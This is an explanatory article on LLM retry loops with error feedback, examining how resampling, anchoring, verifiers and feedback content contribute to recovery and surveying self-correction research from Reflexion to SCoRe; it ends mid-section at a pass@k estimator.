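# When a language model succeeds on a retry with error feedback: better reasoning or just conditioning on the feedback?

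## What changes between a failed attempt and a successful retry

In a retry loop, a language model attempts a task, an outside check rejects the result, and the model tries again with a message about the failure added to its input. Coding assistants work this way when they run a program's tests and rewrite the program after an error. Evaluators use the same loop on mathematics problems with an answer key, or on written answers with a grader.

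Several things change at once between the first try and the second, and some of them can produce a success even if the error feedback is useless. The model may have found its mistake and reasoned better, but a successful retry alone doesn't show that it did.

An attempt is one complete answer to a task, including any reasoning the model writes first, which is called the reasoning trace. The verifier is the tests, answer key or grader that decides whether an attempt passes. A feedback message can contain a verdict, which states only that the attempt failed, and diagnostic content, which describes what went wrong, such as a failing input or an error trace. The recovery rate is the share of failed first attempts that are followed by a success. It measures the whole loop of attempt, feedback and retry, so a high rate doesn't show which part of the loop caused the successes.

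### Why a second draw can differ

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, using its context, which consists of the prompt, any earlier exchange, and the text it has written so far. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. The new token becomes part of the context, and the step repeats. An answer is therefore a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the context.

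Temperature controls how much chance enters. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

When a model chooses between two tokens with scores 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0, by convention, it always picks the top token.

One unlucky token early on can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often four models solved individual questions at many temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. In theory, a model at temperature 0 either always or never solves a given question. They found a common group of fairly easy questions that the models never solved at temperature 0 but often solved at slightly higher temperatures, because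 a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong default answer. A retry on such questions can succeed without any feedback.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Two identical requests can therefore get slightly different scores and, occasionally, a different token. The interface for recent Claude models rejects non-default temperature settings, including 0, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation.

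A single different token can change the outcome of an attempt, because every later token depends on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 software issues. In one case Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched within a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and solved the task. The second run had not received an error message, but if it had been a retry after one, an observer would probably have credited the message with the better approach.

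Another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single run on average, and 52.9% in at least one of five runs. Retrying from the original prompt, without showing the model its earlier attempt or that it failed, is blind resampling, and any claim about feedback has to account for its effect.

### One task, two attempts

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function, `second_largest(xs)`, that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. On the first attempt, the model's reasoning trace contains a plan to sort the list and take the second-to-last element, and the code is `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This works for `[1, 2, 3]`, but for `[5, 5, 3]` it returns 5 instead of 3.

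The verifier rejects the attempt, and the loop appends a message: "Tests failed. `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` returned 5, expected 3." On the retry, the model's trace mentions repeated values. The new code replaces the sorting with a single pass through the list that tracks the largest value so far and the largest value below that, and it passes all the tests.

Five things differ between the two attempts:

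1. The retry is a fresh draw. Some draws from the original prompt would have handled repeated values anyway.
2. The failed answer is now in the context. The model conditions on `sorted(xs)[-2]` as it writes, whether or not the message is any help.
3. The context contains a verdict, "Tests failed", which rules out submitting the same code again.
4. The context contains diagnostic content: an input that breaks the code, the wrong output and the expected one.
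5. The model has written different reasoning, and the final code depends on that reasoning too.

Keeping the failed answer in context can harm the retry because the model may stay close to it, a tendency called anchoring. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call word for word once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Most of this effect came from the call itself, and little from the error message. Systems also differ in how much of the first attempt stays in context. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns by default for its newer models, while many older ones get only the earlier answer. Two evaluators using the same script can therefore be testing retries with different amounts of the first attempt in context.

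Error feedback also varies in quality. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a message that identifies the command that ran, the version of the code, the exit status and the failed check with its output. Even an accurate message like this may show a symptom without making the cause clear. A faulty test is worse because an incorrect expected value can push successive revisions further from correct behaviour. The opposite extreme from detailed feedback is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside information about it.

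An experimenter can control four of the five differences by changing the context or sampling another response. The model produces the fifth, its reasoning, in response to the other four, so the reasoning is partly a result of the feedback and possibly a cause of the success. It may also be hard to observe. For example, the reasoning text that Anthropic returns to users is a summary by a different model, never the raw trace.

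To separate the ingredients, researchers compare experimental conditions, called arms, that ideally differ in one respect. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific hypothesis revision, includes a plan to compare two arms. Both allow an initial proposal and one revision, but only one provides the verifier's account of the proposal's consequences. The arm without feedback also includes a revision because a second attempt may help even without new information. Such comparisons need a matched budget, meaning the same number of attempts or of generated tokens in every arm. Matching attempts doesn't necessarily match tokens, because one arm may produce much longer answers. Another control is placebo feedback, which looks like real feedback but has no useful diagnostic content. For `second_largest`, it might be an error report of the usual length and layout that names no input or output.

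### Why "reasoning or conditioning" is not a clean opposition

There is a conceptual difficulty to deal with before any experiment. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Write $x$ for the task prompt, $r$ for a reasoning trace, $y$ for an answer, $f$ for the feedback and $\theta$ for the weights. If the failed answer stays in the context but its reasoning does not, the two attempts are draws from

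$$(r_1,y_1)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x), \qquad (r_2,y_2)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,f).$$

The model's weights are the same in the failed attempt and the retry. Only the context changes, so any improvement, including better reasoning, comes through conditioning on the new context. Whether the model reasoned better or just conditioned on the feedback therefore can't be answered as an either/or question.

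In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its input with no change to its weights. *Learning without training* (2025) contains a proof that, for a simplified block of a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), processing a context gives exactly the same output as removing the context and updating the weights instead, although the hardware never performs that update. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to more realistic blocks in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and checked it on simple regression tasks. "It learned something" and "it only used its context" can therefore describe the same calculation. This equivalence doesn't show whether a retry involved a better method, because it applies to a context full of useless text as well as to one with an accurate error report.

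A more productive approach is to ask by which route the context affected the answer. Let $c$ stand for the whole context of the retry. Then

$$p_\theta(r_2,y_2\mid c)=p_\theta(r_2\mid c)\,p_\theta(y_2\mid r_2,c).$$

On a retry, both the model's reasoning and its answer depend on the context, which now includes the error message. The message can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. It can also change the answer directly, in which case the written reasoning doesn't cause the change. Experiments can distinguish these two explanations.

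### Four testable meanings of "better reasoning"

People who say that a model reasoned better on a retry could mean any of the following:

1. The strategy changed. A strategy is the method an attempt uses to solve the task, as distinct from its wording or its slips. Going from sorting to a single pass through the list counts. Renaming a variable does not.
2. The gain depends on the feedback being correct and informative. Success is more frequent after a real message than after a placebo or a false diagnosis.
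3. The changed strategy carries the gain. If the model received the same feedback but had to keep its old method, much of the improvement would vanish.
4. The improvement survives removal of the feedback. With the failed attempt and the message deleted, the model still does better on related tasks.

If the weights are fixed and the experimenter restores the original context exactly, the model's output distribution is the same as it was before the retry. An improvement can last only if the experimenter keeps something from the retry, such as a rule the model wrote down, or trains the model on the result. Related tasks are a better test of whether an improvement lasts, because on the same task the model could copy a retained solution.

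The four are logically independent, as `second_largest` shows, except that a changed strategy can't produce a gain unless the strategy changed. In each case below, suppose 40% of samples from the original prompt pass.

Suppose a model sorts in half its attempts and makes a single pass through the data in the other half. Each method passes the tests 40% of the time, and error feedback changes neither the model's choice of method nor the success rates. Some failed sorts will still be followed by successful single passes. In those cases the strategy changed, but the feedback had no effect and the new method was no better than the old one, so later attempts would be no more likely to pass.

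Now suppose the model responds to the real error message by writing `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting. The pass rate rises to 90% after the real message and stays at 40% after a placebo or a false report about empty lists. The gain depends on correct, informative feedback, but the strategy is still to sort and pick by position. When the model is next asked for the third-largest distinct value, without the message, it fails to handle duplicates as often as before. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports a similar result for four models translating ordinary language into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements about time. Their accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with informative feedback than when they were told only that the answer was incorrect and to try again. This is good evidence that the content of the message mattered, but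 it doesn't show whether the models changed their strategy or repaired the one they had.

A retry can also succeed because the model changed strategy, even when the content of the feedback is irrelevant. Suppose any rejection, even a placebo, makes the model switch from sorting to a single pass, and the single pass succeeds 90% of the time because comparing values one by one leads the model to consider equal ones. If telling the model to keep sorting after the rejection returns the pass rate to 40%, the gain came from the change of method, not from the failing input in the message. If the model goes back to sorting on the next task, the improvement hasn't lasted.

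Finally, suppose that after any rejection the model keeps its sorting strategy but writes itself a note to check for repeated values. The experimenter deletes the failed code and the feedback message but keeps the note, and the pass rate on the task of finding the third-largest value rises to 90%. The improvement remains without the feedback, even though the model never changed its strategy and a placebo message would have prompted the same note.

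Comparing the reasoning traces of the failed attempt and the retry is a weak test of whether the new strategy caused the improvement, partly because a model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning ends. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) presents evidence of this. In one check, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the same answer across three samples on 93% of problems. That agreement alone is weak evidence, since the model was about 97% accurate and easy problems also produce agreement. But if an answer can settle early, a persuasive paragraph about duplicates in the retry's trace might have had little to do with the code below it.

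### Why the answer matters

Knowing what caused a successful retry is most immediately useful for deciding whether a feedback method deserves credit. A developer who adds an error-explaining component to a coding assistant will see tasks solved on the second attempt, but some of them would have been solved without it. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a model's own feedback changed accuracy after ten attempts by between −1.2 and +8.7 points relative to ordinary self-refinement, while feedback from the best available teacher model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Accuracy improved over several turns in all these conditions, so improvement alone couldn't identify the useful feedback. A team also can't infer the value of feedback from how well a model does on independent attempts. Across the model and benchmark pairs in *Seq@K* (2026), success after five attempts with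 feedback correlated with success after five independent attempts, but the gains from the later attempts did not correlate.

The answer also affects what to do after a failure. If the diagnostic content causes the recoveries, it makes sense to keep the failed program and repair it. If they come from drawing a new sample, it may be better to discard everything and start again, which avoids anchoring on the failed program and the extra compute of a longer context. Starting again can work well for small code models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), blind resampling had the highest pass rate for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, roughly tied with the best alternative at 7 billion, and used the least compute at all three sizes.

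Pairs of failed and successful attempts also serve as training material or as a source of written rules for future prompts. Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026) extract such rules in *ContraPrompt* and call the added feedback an uncontrolled confound in the comparison. With `second_largest`, for example, a rule-writer might conclude "avoid sorting" from the pair in which the model switched methods by chance, and future attempts would then follow a rule that had never helped. The repair with `set` supports a rule about duplicates, which is compatible with sorting.

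## Finding where the corrective information comes from: research on self-correction

Before crediting a successful retry to the model's reasoning, an evaluator should check whether information about the right answer came from outside the model. The feedback message is the obvious source, but the information can also come from the rule that decides which attempts get a retry, a tool that the model can use only on the second attempt, or a revision prompt that states a requirement missing from the first prompt.

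Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models can correct their own mistakes. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that were called self-correction but used one of these outside sources.

### The positive reports of 2023

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a loop in which a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note about what went wrong. The note goes into the context of the next attempt. With this loop, GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80% when it had a single attempt at each problem.

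The evaluator differed from task to task, and so did the amount of outside information:

- **Question answering.** On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the loop compared each answer with the answer key and told the model whether it was right. Only failed questions got another attempt. GPT-4's accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80% when it also had the relevant text.
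- **Household tasks.** In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, a simple rule triggered a reflection if the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The simulation itself signalled when a task was complete. The model finished 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials.
- **Programming.** The model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the loop ran them. The results of running the code came from outside the model, but the expected outputs were the model's guesses.

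Feedback from tests the model writes itself can be wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, GPT-4 scored 77.1% with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues included useful controls. On HotPotQA, retrying failed questions without reflections solved none of them, even at a temperature of 0.7. This is surprising given how much blind resampling achieves elsewhere, but it suggests that resampling alone didn't produce the gain. Adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than just showing the model its previous attempt. So the reflections probably helped, but only in a loop where the answer key had already identified the failures.

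Another control removed that kind of help by making GPT-4 reflect without running any tests. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, it solved 52% this way, compared with 60% in single attempts and 68% with the full loop. Without tests, it could no longer tell which programs to leave alone and made harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but later studies found the same pattern.

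In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it for up to four rounds without an outside evaluator. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Some of the largest gains were on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses, for example, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

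Mathematics was the exception, with accuracy rising by 0.2 points for two of the models and not at all for the third. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points. Even this favourable study therefore contained evidence that the models could not reliably judge their own maths answers. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 maths and code optimisation cases in which refinement had failed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an inappropriate fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model implemented it badly.

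### Taking away the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the reported improvement depended on access to the correct answers. The models answered a question, then reviewed their answer and answered again for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model chose whether to keep its answer without the key. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotPotQA.

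| Model and benchmark | First answer | After revision, answer key decides when to stop | After two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

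Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Even with the key, the model was never shown the correct answers, but it revised only its wrong ones, so retrying could not lower its score.

Random guessing could produce most of the gain from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options. If a program guessed among the other four whenever GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong, and guessed again among the remaining three if necessary, it would find the right answer half the time. That would raise the score to 87.9% without any reasoning on the retries.

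Without the key, the damage varied a lot with the model and the wording of the review prompt. Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K with one prompt. GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% with a different prompt, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. There is good evidence that the models of 2023 couldn't improve their reasoning this way, but the evidence that revision does serious harm is less consistent.

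Huang and colleagues also found a case where revision helped because the feedback prompt clarified a requirement that the initial prompt had left unclear. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt didn't make clear that the model had to include all of them, but the feedback step asked which were missing. With those prompts, a later version of GPT-3.5 improved from 53.0% coverage of the concepts to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the initial prompt, first attempts reached 81.8%, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

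### Replacing the model's judgement with an exact check

In Huang's experiments the answer key worked only as a stopping rule. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, varied both who checked the answer and how much the model learned from the check. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem that a program can check exactly:

- **Game of 24**: combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
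- **Graph colouring**: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld**: plan a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld**: the same planning problem with obscure names for the actions and objects.

In the self-checking arm, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. Other arms replaced its judgement with an exact verifier, which sent back either a bare verdict or a description of the first error. In the blind resampling arm, the verifier gave no feedback and only ended the loop once a solution passed. A final arm had no verifier. It drew 15 answers and returned the most common one, a method known as self-consistency.

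| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier, verdict only | Verifier, first error | Blind resampling, up to 15 | Most common of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

The last two columns show how much an exact verifier helps when the model gets no feedback. Both methods sample from the original prompt, with the same maximum number of attempts. In Game of 24, the verifier found a correct solution among the samples for 28% of problems, while taking the most common answer solved 6%. The model could often produce a correct solution within 15 attempts, but an external verifier was needed to identify it.

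GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions, including 95.8% of correct graph colourings in separate tests. At that rate, it would reject 15 of the 16 colourings it got right on the first attempt, and the loop would replace them. This explains how self-checking could reduce accuracy from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, the one task where self-checking helped, it rejected only about 15% of correct plans.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the level of feedback made very little difference. This fits three of the four tasks, but in Blocksworld the model solved 87% of problems when told about the first error and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong. With 100 problems per task, that gap is too large to dismiss as noise. The results suggest that most of the gain often comes from the verifier stopping at a correct answer, and that the content of the feedback sometimes adds a lot.

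### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction requires a model to notice an error and repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a program did most of the marking.

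The models were much less reliable than the people. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none for only 52.9% of traces. Asking about each step separately didn't solve the problem, and it made the models more likely to report errors in traces that had none, perhaps because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues supplied the marked location of the mistake. They kept everything before the mistaken step, resampled that step up to eight times until it came out differently, and let PaLM 2 continue from there. In a control condition, they went back to a random step instead. On the object-tracking task, going back to the mistake fixed 43.9% of wrong answers, compared with 20.4% for a random step. Across the five tasks, going back to a random step fixed between 29% and 59% as many answers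 as going back to the mistake. Knowing the location helped, but a good part of the apparent repair ability came from sampling a new continuation.

The method used no written explanation or critique of the mistake, only its location, which determined what to discard. This was still outside information, and it also indicated whether a trace contained a mistake, since traces with no marked mistake were left unchanged.

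*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in wrong solutions to maths word problems even when given a reference solution. This matters for retries in which the feedback includes the expected answer, because a model can produce that answer without having worked out which step of its first attempt was wrong.

### Which comparisons are unfair

By 2024 the literature contained dozens of self-correction methods, with results that seemed to contradict each other. In a survey of work up to May of that year, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced many of the contradictions to the design of the comparisons. They identified three main problems:

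- **Unrealistic information.** The loop uses something that wouldn't be available in practice, usually the correct answer. Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment is an example.
- **A weak first attempt.** The first prompt is vague or contains faulty examples, or the model gets a useful tool only when it revises. One method, RARR, used web search to check its answers but not to write them.
- **A weak baseline.** The study compares the revised answer only with a single first answer, although the same computing budget would have paid for several independent attempts.

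Running a program's tests doesn't make the first attempt unfair in this scheme, because the tests can't be run until the model has written some code. A retry loop with real tests can therefore be a fair way to study correction with outside help, but it can't show that a model corrects itself unaided.

If the hidden tests that determine the final score also decide which programs get a retry, the loop has the same advantage as one with an answer key. An evaluator can check for this by reading the loop's code and noting what information it uses to decide whether to retry, what to put in the message, and which attempt to submit.

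Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model improving its reasoning on general tasks with feedback it had produced through prompting alone. They found that models did succeed on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name several politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also found that reliable outside feedback worked well, and that training could teach self-correction, although many of the supervised methods needed more than 100,000 examples. They concluded that models could usually refine an answer given reliable feedback, but had trouble producing that feedback.

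### The two rates that decide the net effect

Simple arithmetic explains much of the remaining disagreement. Let $a$ be the accuracy of first attempts, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

so the change is

$$a'-a = (1-a)f - ab.$$

Revision therefore helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

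At 50% accuracy, the fixing rate only has to exceed the breaking rate for a retry to raise accuracy. At 80% it has to be more than four times as high, and at 95% more than 19 times. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, then fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones. It gains six tasks and loses eight. Someone who looked only at the failed tasks would see a 30% recovery rate and might conclude that the model was good at correcting itself.

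In the object-tracking result from Tyen and colleagues, going back to the marked mistake fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the model already is. Those rates would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6%, but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is $f/(f+b)$, or about 87%, where $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers fixed and $b$ is the fraction of right answers broken. The estimate of $b$ is uncertain because it comes from just three of 45 traces.

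The rule also helps explain why unaided revision gives poor results for strong models on easy benchmarks. In Huang's sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 got 191 right at the first attempt. Even if it had fixed all nine mistakes, breaking nine of its correct answers, fewer than 5%, would have cancelled out the gain. On a benchmark this easy, even a model that is good at repairing errors can gain very little from unaided revision.

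With a perfect verifier, right answers never go back for revision, so $b=0$ and the gain is $(1-a)f$, where $f$ is the recovery rate. Any recovery, including one from a lucky draw, raises the score.

Without a verifier, each rate depends on two things: how often the model decides to change an answer, and what happens when it does. Write $d_w$ and $d_r$ for the shares of wrong and right answers that it changes, $q_w$ for the share of changed wrong answers that become right, and $q_r$ for the share of changed right answers that become wrong. Then

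$$f=d_wq_w, \qquad b=d_rq_r.$$

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has similar values of $d_w$ and $d_r$. Even good repairs may then not be enough to raise accuracy, particularly when most first answers are right. Better error detection raises $d_w$ or lowers $d_r$, while better repair raises $q_w$. Tyen's experiments suggest that detection was the more serious weakness in 2023 models.

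### Training a model to correct itself

Training can change both detection and repair. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called SCoRe. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In SCoRe, the reward depended on checking answers against the correct ones, but only during training. At test time, the model was told in a second prompt that there might be an error and asked to correct its solution if necessary, whether or not its first answer was right.

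With simpler training methods, a model can get a high reward by writing the best first answer it can and then leaving it alone. One supervised model did this, scoring 55.0% on both attempts without fixing or breaking a single answer. SCoRe counters the problem in two stages. The first stage trains the model to get the second attempt right while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness, so the model earns extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and loses reward for spoiling a right one.

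The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kumar and colleagues reported fixed and broken answers as shares of all problems. The rates below are recalculated to match the formula, with fixed answers as a share of wrong first answers and broken answers as a share of right first answers.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Ratio of the rates | Ratio needed |
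|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Supervised training on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 6.2 | 1.5 |

SCoRe's headline result on MATH was a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Its accuracy rose 4.4 points between attempts, while the original model's fell 11.2. Nearly all of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to keep its first answer.

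Programming gave a different result. On HumanEval, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of all problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers. The same training method can improve accuracy through either rate, so an evaluator needs to report both.

Self-correction with SCoRe also beat repeated sampling when both used 32 solutions per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5. A trained model can evidently make good use of a second pass even without outside information at test time. The information that made this possible came from the rewards during training and is now stored in the weights.

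Models can also correct themselves within a single reasoning trace, before they answer. In a retry experiment, such corrections are part of the first attempt. Training that encourages them could raise first-attempt accuracy and leave fewer, harder failures for the retry. The measured gain from retrying might then shrink even though the model has become better at catching its own mistakes.

### The evidence from 2026

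Recent results on prompting alone are mixed, partly because studies use different tasks and baselines. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reported gains over ordinary prompting on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning problems and word games. The gains were most consistent where answers were easy to verify, which agrees with the earlier survey. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and weaker ones sometimes couldn't make useful revisions. The study didn't compare revision with drawing more samples, so it doesn't show whether revision was the best use of the extra computation.

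Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made that comparison for three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei used 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks and never revealed the correct answers to any method. Each method was compared with majority voting over as many independent answers as could be generated with the same number of tokens.

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. All ten involved a model inspecting its own work. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the vote on one benchmark and 6.3 below on the other. A version of Reflexion that always retried scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below.

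In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as one ordinary attempt, despite using roughly five to six times as many tokens. Revision can therefore lose to the vote without lowering accuracy, because spending the same tokens on independent answers would have raised it.

The standard version of Reflexion failed less visibly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model labeled every one of its answers correct, so the loop never retried and both rates were zero. Its accuracy looked respectable because the method had become a single attempt. Evaluators should therefore record how often a self-correction loop revises an answer.

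Mirzaei also tested the models' judgement separately, by having each model draw eight answers and pick the best, then comparing its choice with the most common answer among the eight. The two smaller models' choices did worse than the most common answer by 5.3 to 17.3 points. At 7 billion parameters the gap was only 1.3 to 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Although judgement improved with size, rewriting still did worse than sampling. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results don't show whether a frontier model would do better by revising or by sampling again.

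Without a verifier, the practical problem is deciding which revisions to keep. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats this as a separate decision from whether to ask for a revision, and audits 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal inference. It sorts the outcomes into four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong before and after revision.

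Evaluators of retry loops can use the same four categories, but a loop that retries only failures will never produce the two that start with a correct answer. To estimate the breaking rate, they can put a sample of passing attempts through the same revision step, with a prompt that doesn't reveal whether the answer was right. The result indicates how often the loop would break correct answers if it were deployed without a reliable verifier.

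## Measuring what another attempt would gain without feedback

A retry loop with a reliable verifier never revises a correct answer, so retries can't lower its score. To judge whether feedback contributed, an evaluator has to know how much the score would have risen without it. Blind resampling provides that baseline. If the model is an agent that edits files, the evaluator has to restore the files before each retry, because leftover edits carry information from one attempt to the next.

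### How many failures a blind retry recovers

Suppose each independent draw solves a task with probability $p$, which varies from task to task. The probability of failing once and then succeeding is $p(1-p)$, so the expected recovery rate among failures is

$$R=\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]},$$

where $E$ is the average over tasks.

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of passing a task on each attempt, and that out of 100 tasks, half have $p=0.8$ and half have $p=0.1$. On average, first attempts pass 40 of the easier tasks and 5 of the harder ones, or 45% overall. The 55 failures are 10 easier tasks and 45 harder ones. One retry without feedback solves 8 of the easier tasks and 4.5 of the harder ones, which is 12.5 out of 55, or 22.7%. A second such retry on the remaining failures raises the share recovered to 33%. A recovery rate in the twenties or thirties is therefore not, by itself, evidence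 that feedback had any effect.

The pass rate of first attempts doesn't settle what the blind recovery rate will be. If all 100 tasks had $p=0.45$, first attempts would still pass 45% of the time, but a blind retry would recover 45% of the failures. If the model always solved 45 of the tasks and never solved the other 55, a blind retry would recover nothing. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives a general relation that amounts to

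$$R=\mu-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $p$. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more the failures consist of hard tasks, and the less a blind retry recovers. An evaluator has to measure the rate for the model and tasks in question.

Huang also estimated the effect of blind retries for a real coding agent, using four recorded runs of GPT-5 in the OpenHands agent framework on each of 500 software issues. Huang put each issue's runs in every possible order and stopped each sequence at its first success. The agent solved 59.7% of the issues with one attempt, 66.1% with up to two, 68.5% with up to three and 70.0% with up to four. The first blind retry recovered about 16% of first-attempt failures, and three retries recovered about 26%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured DeepSWE-preview's success rates for one run and for five, which imply that four blind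 retries would recover about 28% of its first-attempt failures.

### Estimating the baseline with pass@k

One blind retry per failed task gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually draw several samples for every task and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased estimator. If $c$ of the $n$ samples for a task are correct, then

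$$\text{pass@}k=E\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

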